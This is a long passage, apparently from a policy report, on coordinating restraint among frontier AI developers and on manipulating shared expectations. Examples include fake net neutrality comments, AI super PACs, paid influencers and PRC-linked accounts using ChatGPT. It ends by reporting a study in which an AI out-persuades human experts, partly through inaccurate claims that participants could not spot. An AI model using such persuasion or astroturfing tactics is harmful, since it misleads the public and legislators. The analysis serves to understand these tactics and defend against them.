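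Critics mostly suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the dates. On 26 October, Anthropic's listing documents disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The shares began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei published an essay presenting the delay as an example of responsible conduct. The share price rose about 7 percent that morning. The blog concedes that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed to the rise.

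The listing documents also count in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement in them would carry legal risk. Even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of a lead that investors were paying for.

Self-interest doesn't rule out coordination. In an assurance game, a company that waits because it expects its rival to wait is serving its own interests. A company's action would count as evidence against coordination if it had nothing to do with what the company expected of others. Anthropic's delay looks like such an action. It was a safety measure, and perhaps an expensive one, but Anthropic did not make it depend on any rival.

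Amodei describes another way one company's conduct can spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he objects that a candidate who wants to fit in may name the practice whether or not it mattered to her, giving the other company a false impression of what engineers want. The practice could then spread through preference falsification, which Kuran mostly described as keeping unpopular arrangements in place.

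### Making a promise worth believing

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may carry no information, even when both sides would most like to cooperate. In Alder's original table, a company that plans to rush gets 3 if its rival waits and 2 if its rival also rushes. It therefore wants its rival to wait, and will promise restraint whether or not it means it. Gary Charness tested this in a laboratory in 2000 and found that players coordinated much more often when they exchanged messages before choosing. People therefore seem to be more trusting, or more honest, than Aumann's argument implies, though a chief executive with shareholders may be less so.

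Some public statements cost the speaker money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Few people would do that without believing what they said. His resignation was evidence of his own beliefs, but it gave OpenAI no reason to expect Anthropic to wait.

Outside verification helps because it provides evidence of what a company does. Suppose Alder thinks there is an even chance that Birch is keeping a promise to hold back, and an evaluator inside Birch then publishes a clean report. If the evaluator would publish a clean report 95 percent of the time when Birch is keeping the promise and 20 percent of the time when it is cheating, Alder's confidence rises to 83 percent, above the 2/3 it needs to hold back too. If the evaluator would miss half of all cheating, the same report raises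 Alder's confidence to only 65.5 percent, and Alder rushes. The numbers are invented, but they show why the evaluator's terms of access matter.

Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and cannot block publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs permission to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo will have a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently, but it can report a refusal.

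These arrangements are better than a press release, but a small team can easily miss things. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares them with the resident examiners at large banks, who have bigger teams and decades of practice. Tech Trenches adds that when METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, so a rival has to take the six-week delay partly on trust.

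Even with verification, someone still has to go first. Suppose six companies would each pause if the other five did. None has a threshold of 0, so none pauses. They could instead each sign a pledge that binds only once all six have signed. Each company can sign safely because it is not bound unless the others sign too. The same method would get Granovetter's stalled crowd to act. If all 100 people submit their thresholds in writing, whoever collects them will see that everyone's condition is met when everyone joins, including that of the person who wanted two companions. Governments use this method in treaties. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined.

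Anthropic's June offer was only a rough version of such a pledge. The company said what it "expected" to do, but did not specify exactly which developers had to agree. Felstead notes that Anthropic acknowledged a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it, and who decides. Tech Trenches calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A pledge that took effect once five of six companies signed would prevent a single holdout from blocking it, but the holdout might be the least careful company, and it would be the only one still advancing the frontier. No version of the pledge would help with a company that preferred to rush while everyone else waited, because that company would either sign and cheat or refuse to sign.

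American companies that signed a formal pledge together might also be breaking the law. Felstead explains that competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually violate antitrust law, and courts may rule against the agreement without considering the reasons for it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding. A company can pause by itself with little legal risk, but a formal agreement to pause is very risky, and the terms that would make it credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence that it exists. Felstead thinks a scheme in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though still legally risky.

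A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same point would largely remove this difficulty, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also serve the same purpose as a conditional pledge, since each company could wait knowing that its rivals had to. That assurance might allow much longer waits. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

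## How does manipulating shared expectations differ from ordinary disinformation?

*Disinformation* means false or misleading claims spread to deceive, such as a claim that a dangerous model is safe. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier use a different term, *common-knowledge attack*, for an operation aimed at the shared expectations on which a political system depends. A law that makes every developer wait, or a pledge that binds only once all have signed, works because each company expects the others to comply. Someone who wanted either to fail could attack that expectation without disputing the law or the danger. Farrell and Schneier were writing about elections rather than AI, and the best evidence comes from elections and Chinese social media.

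### Common and contested knowledge

In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) treat a country as an information system and ask where it is open to attack and what an attacker would want, as a security engineer would for a computer network. Their answer depends on two kinds of knowledge, which they explain more fully in *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018). *Common political knowledge* is what people in a society broadly agree on, such as who governs and how elections work, while *contested political knowledge* is what they disagree about, such as how high taxes should be. "Common knowledge" has a looser meaning here than in the example of Agnes and Bertram on the mountain, who needed an endless chain of each knowing that the other knew.

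Democracies and autocracies need different mixtures of the two.

| | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will hold power in the long run | Contested | Common |
| Whether elections are fair | Common | No agreement needed |
| Which political groups exist, how much support they have and who might join whom | Common | Contested |

In a democracy, parties compete for voters with different proposals because they don't know who will win the next election, but they have to agree on how to choose the winner. An autocracy is safer when its opponents cannot tell how many of them there are. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government required everyone to support it in public, so citizens had little idea how many others hated it. The government was slow to notice that they were telling each other on Facebook, and when an incident set off a protest, people quickly organised mass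 demonstrations.

The same operation can therefore protect an autocracy and damage a democracy, even though it makes people in both doubt one another. Suppose somebody fills a country's websites with contradictory rumours and invented activists until nobody can tell which groups are real. In an autocracy, a person who might have joined the opposition stays at home because the regime could have invented the group inviting her. In a democracy, voters lose track of what their fellow citizens want and which parties they can trust, and argument between them becomes pointless.

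### Attacking an election without changing a vote

Farrell and Schneier call this first technique *flooding*. A *confidence attack* is instead meant to make people doubt the institutions that add up their choices, such as elections and the census.

Schneier and Farrell (2018) give several examples in *The Most Damaging Election Disinformation Campaign Came From Donald Trump, Not Russia*. In 2014, after protests brought down Ukraine's Russia-friendly government, Russia tried to hack the system that would announce the country's election results. The false totals would not have changed any votes, but Ukrainians would have seen two sets of results. Officials stopped the attack at the last moment. On 4 November 2016, days before the American presidential election, "Guccifer 2.0," a front for Russian military intelligence, claimed that the Democrats were likely to rig the vote by hacking. If Hillary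 Clinton had won, as most people expected, the claim would have given the losing side a reason to reject her victory.

Accepting electoral defeat is a little like the assurance game. Each party would rather keep holding elections than fight over every result, as long as the other also leaves office when it loses. A voter who thinks this year's count was honest may still want her party to cheat next time because she expects the other side to. *Democracy's Dilemma* (Schneier on Security, 2019), an essay by the same pair, warns that such distrust can reinforce itself.

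Schneier and Farrell think domestic politicians can do more damage than foreign agents. In November 2018, President Trump claimed, without evidence, that Democrats were stealing Senate elections in Florida and Arizona. People retweeted his posts about this more than 270,000 times. The United States can sanction Russian agents but has no comparable response to its own president.

The pair admit that nobody knows how well the Russian operations worked. They cite one book that found no measurable long-term effect, and other research finding that Fox News did far more than Russia to spread false stories. Their theory explains how an attack on expectations could do harm, but the 2016 campaign is weak evidence that one has.

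### What Chinese censors delete

There is better evidence about what the Chinese government tries to prevent. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors had reached them. They later checked which posts had disappeared and found that censors had removed about 13 percent.

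Chinese censors deleted posts that criticized the government about as often as posts that supported it, which suggests that their purpose was not to protect the government from criticism. They deleted about 80 percent of both kinds when the posts concerned an event linked to protest, such as the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, but only about 10 percent when the posts concerned a policy, such as the one-child policy. One blogger accused a city's officials of greed and of keeping mistresses, and the post stayed up. Another condemned a man who had carried out bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of homes, and praised the government's efforts to compensate families, but censors quickly deleted the post.

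King and colleagues conclude that the government mainly wanted to stop people from acting together outside its control. They describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains." However, censors always deleted many posts that contained pornography or criticised the censors themselves. The study could not count what people were too frightened to write, and its posts date from before Xi Jinping became China's leader, so they may be a poor guide to what censors delete now. *Dilemma of Criticism* quotes research from 2014 in which scholars instead argue that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

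### What the Chinese government adds

China's government also writes its own posts and publishes them under the names of apparently ordinary people. Journalists and many academics assumed that these writers argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked this against emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014.

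The people writing fake social media posts for the Chinese government almost never argued with anybody. Most of their posts praised China, celebrated the history of the Communist Party or offered inspiring slogans. The writers were mostly government employees, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, and there was no sign that they were paid extra. They also posted in coordinated bursts, which suggests they aimed to change the subject whenever people might otherwise have started to organise. King and colleagues estimate that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year across China. That figure is an extrapolation from one district, so the content of the posts is better established than their number.

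The Chinese government's writers posted cheerful messages and never tried to win arguments, which made them hard for other internet users to recognise. King and colleagues examined posts by people whom other users had accused of working for the government. Of these posts, 65 percent were arguments or taunts about foreign countries, and only 5 percent were the cheerful kind.

These findings mostly fit Farrell and Schneier's account of autocracy, but the two governments hid different things. Tunisia's tried to hide how many people disliked it, whereas China's let thousands of complaints stand and deleted news of people gathering. A report of a protest shows readers that other people are prepared to act, while a complaint shows only that somebody else is angry. If the Chinese censors were right about which is more dangerous to them, knowing that others share an opinion matters less than expecting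 them to act on it. Likewise, for engineers who have all signed a letter about AI risk, knowing that they share a concern may matter less than expecting each other to act on it.

### What sets the two apart

Ordinary disinformation about AI would try to change what people believe about the technology, for example by denying that a model can help someone build a weapon. Manipulating shared expectations means trying to change what people believe about each other, for example by claiming that no other company is really doing safety tests, or that hardly anyone else wants them. These claims may also be false, but they can lead a company to stop testing even if it remains just as worried about its model.

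Disinformation has to mislead people, while an attack on expectations can use accurate information. Somebody who wanted Alder to distrust Birch could publicise every test Birch finished late and ignore those it finished on time. The Chinese posts were mostly slogans and cheering, which are neither true nor false, but the people who wrote them lied about who they were.

A lie about a model's safety works only on people who believe it, but a claim that others are cheating can also work on people who don't believe it, as long as they suspect that somebody else does. Similarly, a depositor who knows that her bank is solvent still has reason to withdraw her money if she thinks other depositors might withdraw theirs.

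The two also call for different remedies. Evidence about the model can correct a false claim about it. Restoring trust in a process requires that people can check it and know that others can too. For elections, Schneier on Security's *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* (2019) recommends permanent paper ballots and random audits, which make fraud harder and give the losing side evidence to examine. In *Democracy's Dilemma* (2019), a reply to Farrell and Schneier, the writer Astra Taylor argues that such remedies treat symptoms and that the underlying problem lies in the political economy of the internet. If she is right, audits could restore confidence in one election while platforms continue to profit from new rumours.

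### A hypothetical campaign against Alder and Birch

Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed to three months of testing, with the same payoffs as in the original assurance game. Each will wait only if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will. Each is 75 percent confident. Alder's expected payoff is 3 from waiting and 2.75 from rushing, so it waits.

Dozens of accounts claiming to belong to engineers then appear online and allege that both companies are secretly skipping the tests. They don't mention how dangerous the models are. Alder knows the claim about itself is false and sees no reason to believe the one about Birch, but Birch might believe the one about Alder. Alder puts the chance of this at one in five and thinks Birch would then certainly rush. Its estimate of the chance that Birch will wait therefore falls from 75 percent to four-fifths of that, or 60 percent. Waiting is now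 worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so Alder rushes. Birch reasons the same way and rushes too.

The agreement has collapsed although neither company believed the story. If asked how dangerous their models were, both chief executives would give the same answers as before the campaign. Either company could call the other to deny cheating, but a company that was cheating would deny it too.

The campaign succeeds because the agreement was already fragile. When each company is 75 percent confident that the other will wait, it will rush if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other believes the rumour. If each had started at 95 percent, the same one-in-five suspicion would have lowered its confidence to 76 percent, and both would have waited. If they had started at 60 percent, both would have rushed even without the campaign. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would rush with or without it,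 however confident it was in the other.

### When a correction spreads the doubt

A regulator who noticed the fake accounts early might want to expose them on television. Suppose that at this stage Alder thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that Birch has heard the rumour, and a 50 percent chance that Birch would believe it if so. The chance that Birch believes the rumour is then 5 percent, which leaves Alder's confidence at about 71 percent, still high enough for it to wait.

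After the broadcast, Alder can be sure that Birch has heard the rumour. The denial may cut the chance that Birch believes it from 50 to 20 percent, but 20 percent is greater than 5 percent, so Alder's confidence falls to 60 percent and it rushes. The regulator told the truth and convinced most of the doubters, but still broke the agreement. If Birch had certainly heard the rumour already, the same broadcast would have raised Alder's confidence from 37.5 to 60 percent, though not by enough to save the agreement.

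An attacker may even want people to discover the operation. Schneier on Security's *Commentary on US Election Security* (2017) says that somebody stealing an election has to avoid detection, while somebody attacking its legitimacy usually hopes the attack will be discovered. The second attacker could plant suspicious software on a few counties' computers without changing any votes, then wait for an investigator to find it. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Motherboard that it is much easier to convince people that someone tampered with an election than to tamper with one.

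This happened, in effect, to a public consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017. The commission had proposed to repeal *net neutrality*, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and it received more than 22 million comments. Millions appeared to be fake and used the names of people who hadn't written them, some of whom were dead. Most comments that were neither form letters nor automatically generated opposed the repeal. But once everybody knew about the fakes, officials had an excuse to discount the real comments too. Although the exposure was accurate, it made the consultation less useful as evidence of what people wanted.

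Corrections do not always backfire. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested short AI-written arguments that warned readers about five myths concerning that year's American election. The warnings worked for at least a week, with no sign of a backlash. That is encouraging, but it concerns people's own beliefs. A company in Alder's position also has to judge what others made of the correction, so an inspector's report on what Birch was doing would reassure it more than a statement that the rumours were false.

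### A false impression that produces restraint

Deception can also push companies towards safety. In another hypothetical case, Alder and Birch are each 60 percent confident that the other will wait, and both are about to rush. An official falsely tells each company that the other has signed a binding promise to wait. Each company's confidence rises to 80 percent, which makes waiting worth 3.2 and rushing 2.8. Both wait the full three months, and each ends up with 4 instead of 2. The promises were fictional, but the implied prediction that both companies would wait has come true, much as the rumour about Merton's bank did.

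The official's lie would work until somebody asked to see the signatures. After that, the companies would be less likely to believe a true announcement. If the lie won restraint for one release but made restraint impossible for the next two, each company would gain 2 and then lose 4. The official also can't be sure that both companies are in an assurance game. If Birch would get 5 by rushing alone, it would use the false assurance to rush, and Alder, which had trusted the official, would get nothing.

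A false appearance of agreement can last a long time when honesty is dangerous, as it did in East Germany. But it can then collapse quickly, because nobody had a reason of their own to support it. The official could have avoided the risk by asking both companies to sign a pledge that took effect only if both signed. Both companies preferred joint restraint at 60 percent confidence, so they would probably have agreed.

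### Does the distinction hold?

A single message can change both what people believe about the facts and what they expect of one another. The false claim that Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election worked as ordinary disinformation by persuading many people. In written testimony to a House committee, Rothschild (2022) says that many of the rioters who attacked the Capitol went to Washington because disinformation had convinced them that Trump had won and that the vice president could deliver his victory. But someone who thought that he alone believed the claim would probably have stayed at home. The claim also led its believers to expect that others would join them, and led everyone else to expect that millions of their fellow citizens might not accept the result. Ordinary disinformation and the manipulation of shared expectations are therefore better understood as two effects that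 a message can have than as two separate kinds of message.

Part of the theory also fits AI policy poorly, because a confidence attack needs existing confidence to destroy, and there isn't much yet. Most Americans know when an election will take place and roughly how officials will count the votes, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Developers have not agreed on what counts as a good test, and no body gives verdicts that all of them accept. Independent evaluators started work at Anthropic only in October 2026.

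Flooding is the more plausible threat to coordination on AI safety. Someone who opposed safety measures could keep institutions from gaining trust instead of attacking a trusted one, or could keep engineers, voters and companies unsure of what the others would support. This is closer to what the Chinese government does at home than to what Guccifer 2.0 did in 2016. Schneier on Security describes flooding as the lesser danger for democracies, which can probably survive some confusion about what citizens believe better than an attack on their elections. For AI, flooding may be the greater danger, because companies must rely mostly on their beliefs about one another until there are institutions they can trust. If evaluators become widely trusted, opponents will have reason to attack their reports.

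### When is it manipulation?

Honest people try to change shared expectations too, as the Center for AI Safety did with its one-sentence statement and Apple did with its Super Bowl advertisement. Changing what people expect of each other therefore cannot be enough to make an act manipulative. Any one of these features would be:

- **A hidden source.** The speaker pretends to be someone else, or to be many people. Withholding a name is different. An engineer who stays anonymous because she fears for her job is not posing as a crowd.
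- **Faked numbers.** Somebody invents signatures, comments or poll results. This is particularly effective against second-order beliefs, because they are often beliefs about how many people hold a view.
- **Indifference to truth.** The speaker would make the same claim whether or not it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this attitude worse than lying, since a liar at least keeps track of the truth. It is also the hardest feature to prove.

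The criteria are easiest to apply when the conclusion is true and the evidence for it is fake. Verasight found that most Americans want independent reviewers to examine powerful AI systems. If a safety group sent Congress 10,000 letters under invented names asking for such reviews, it would be manipulating Congress even though it described public opinion correctly. Legislators who found out might then ignore genuine letters. The group might feel justified if it thought its opponents were doing the same. Some supporters of Doug Jones, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Alabama in 2017, apparently felt that way when they created a fake Facebook page to divide Republicans. Schneier on Security suggests they were partly copying what they believed Russia had done for Trump.

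Selective use of real numbers is harder to judge. The AI Policy Institute found 63 percent support for a ban on more powerful AI, but another question produced 21 percent. A campaigner who quotes the first figure without knowing about the second has made an honest mistake. A campaigner on either side who knows both figures and quotes only the one that suits her doesn't care whether her readers get an accurate picture.

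On the industry's side, Sam Altman did not hide the source of his 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which he gave under his own name. The warning was manipulation by the third criterion if it was only a sales pitch, as one official later decided, but it was a warning that may have been mistaken if Altman had good reason to believe it at the time. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing what he had been told.

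The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" passes all three tests, but only because Altman disclosed that OpenAI helped shape the wording. If he had not, readers would have thought employees had written it independently and overestimated how willing engineers were to defy their employers. *AI 2027* also passes, since its authors gave their names and did not hide their later median estimates.

Sincere people can do as much damage as manipulators. Before the 2020 census, activists urged immigrants not to fill in the form, fearing that the government would use the answers to deport people. But a census that misses many immigrants is less accurate and easier to dispute. A safety researcher who honestly believes that no company will ever keep a promise to pause, and says so in every interview, could likewise lower Alder's confidence in Birch from 75 percent to 60. So could an executive who honestly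 believes that China will never slow down. Neither is manipulating anyone, and the right response is to show them any evidence that they are wrong.

Suppose an engineer at Birch reveals, anonymously and truthfully, that the company has stopped testing. Her report would end the agreement as surely as the fake accounts did, but Alder would be better off for reading it, because it would get 2 instead of the 0 it would have got by waiting while Birch rushed.

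## Who has tried to manipulate expectations about AI, and what protects against it?

The best-documented case of faked public opinion in the United States is the 2017 consultation on net neutrality. Fake comments gave officials an excuse to discount the real ones, and New York's Attorney General later worked out where most of the fakes came from. Comparing the AI campaigns with this case makes them easier to judge, because most of them hid less.

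### Who faked the net neutrality comments

Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on net neutrality in 2017 were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry and 7.7 million from a 19-year-old college student, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* Nobody knows who sent the rest of the fake comments. The student, who was defending net neutrality, made up the names. The industry's campaign against it used real people's names and personal details without their consent, Law & Crime reports.

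Broadband for America, a group whose backers included AT&T, Comcast and Charter, had its lobbying firm hire three *lead generators*, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Fierce Network quotes the New York Attorney General's finding that the group wanted to "manufacture" grassroots support for repealing net neutrality rules and give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The lead generators were supposed to find people willing to comment, but they submitted millions of comments for people who had never agreed. They later paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited earnings. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, though she said they had ignored warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

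Pai had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived, and the commission approved it that December, so the fake comments probably did not change the result. Nobody seems to have measured their effect on what people believed. The industry wanted to give Pai apparent public support to cite, since he did not need persuading.

### The super PACs

A *super PAC* is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it reports its donors and does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, except Public First's total in June, which comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says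 it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main known funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by June |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
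| Of those, elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

This was mostly open lobbying, because anyone could look up who funded the super PACs. A voter who saw only the advertisements would have had a harder time telling who was behind them. Leading the Future supplied most of the money for Think Big, a committee that opposed Bores. Public First works alongside Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. None of these groups mentions AI in its name.

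Each network also includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, Build American AI on one side and Public First Action on the other. Public First Action has presented itself as opposing "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that the group's only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, since the group backed many candidates in safe seats. The race involving Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, is also a poor test. He lost after the industry's side spent $8 million against him, but his supporters at Public First had spent almost twice as much. After that primary, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

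The spending may have done more to change what legislators expect. A legislator who watched Bores lose in June could have concluded that regulating AI ends careers, whatever voters think of it. By November many politicians were drawing the opposite conclusion. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe Democrats who campaigned against data centres and won in Texas and Ohio. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Jacquez works for a progressive group and would like that to be true. Democrats also did well generally that year, so AI may have decided few of these races.

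Charities also pay for messages about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety published their 2023 statements under their own names, so these were open advocacy, even if few readers knew who funded the two organisations.

### Supporters at about a dollar each

Leading the Future's organisers launched Build American AI in 2025 to run advertisements on policy, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It soon claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online advertisements to collect their names, about a dollar per name. The advertisements asked people to help America's AI industry "beat China" by entering their contact details. Some said only that Congress had to act now, so even people who wanted much stricter regulation could have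 agreed with them.

Unlike many of the names on the net neutrality comments, these supporters are probably real people who chose to sign up. Their number is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of commitment. A legislator who hears of half a million grassroots supporters may think they would call her office or change their vote, but entering an email address on a web page is poor evidence of either. Brad Carson, a rival who helps lead Public First Action, called the list "vaporware." Nobody has shown that it changed a legislator's mind.

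The group's campaign in favour of data centres is more open, because the public can see who is behind the message, though not who is funding it. In August 2026 the group announced that it had about $50 million in cash and would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Its message is that America should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families and the environment.

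### Paid influencers

Build American AI also paid social media influencers, in a campaign that WIRED uncovered. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* cites Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers. She labelled her post of 1 April as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. The Insider later found that the post had been edited to name Build American AI.

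The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, worries that China will get her children's data, and says she is on America's team. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says the influencers' talking points also covered jobs and national security. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the groups behind the campaign.

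Technology companies had been making the same argument to Congress for years under their own names. The script presents it as something an ordinary parent has just discovered. Even if five such videos don't convince a viewer that China is dangerous, they may well convince her that other parents think so.

A second influencer campaign instead defended the sale of American chips to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles, mostly without disclosing it. Many of the articles supported the chip sales, called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke", or attacked people who warn about AI.

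The evidence comes from the influencers' short links, each of which passed through a tracking site before reaching the article and carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the links then opened pages whose addresses included the name of Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers per click or sign-up. The investigation traced more than 8,000 posts this way. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns did.

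This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and weaker evidence about who paid for them. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Others were connected to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports no conclusive link to Nvidia, which gains from chip sales to China. Urban Legend declined to comment. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the investigation, campaigns on AI safety, so it has its own interest in the subject. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI, so someone worried about the technology may have paid influencers too.

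The Midas Project thinks the posts on chip sales were meant to make it look as if Trump's supporters approved of the sales, at a time when several Republican legislators did not. If so, this is the clearest attempt among the AI cases to change what politicians believe about other people's opinions. The influencers who supported the sales have about 14 million followers. Nobody has measured whether any legislator noticed the posts.

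### Fake Americans from China

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the first as probably the work of a private technology company whose clients include Chinese provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write short comments and make cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these with links to real news stories. In one work report, they recommended giving each fake account a believable daily life and having the accounts interact.

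The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI thinks it belonged to a network on X in which many accounts told versions of the same false story, that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and the theft had made their lives worse. OpenAI's models do not appear to have written any of those posts. The posts spread disinformation about OpenAI's security and, by coming from many supposed victims, made the complaint look widespread.

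Neither operation spread far. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category on a scale of how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and most posts attracted little or no response. OpenAI has reasons to publicise such operations, since it needs data centres and was itself a target, so its admission that these failed is more believable.

Some supporters of data centres have claimed much more. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributed part of the local opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money." Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah, said he had found two "cells" there working for the Chinese government. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* checked one of them, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah. O'Leary had spoken of millions from the Chinese Communist Party, but the group's revenue in 2024 was about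 $200,000, much the same as in the previous ten years. Both accused organisations denied the claim. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, said his team had not found much.

An accusation like O'Leary's can make real people look invented, the opposite of what the fake net neutrality comments did. Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, and a legislator who believed O'Leary might ignore that opposition. O'Leary may have been sincere, and the accusation did not work in Utah. He agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

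### What AI can do in an experiment

All of this took staff, and AI could replace many of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

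| Human persuaders | Their shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as a human debater. Its usual reply was 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

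The AI persuaded people mainly by making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost over £23, while the equivalent text from an AI would probably have cost pennies.

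Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who returned, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These results are strong, but few campaigns can create the conditions behind them. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The Chinese operators could produce short comments easily with AI, but it could not get them an audience, and almost nobody read the comments.

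### Simulating a crowd

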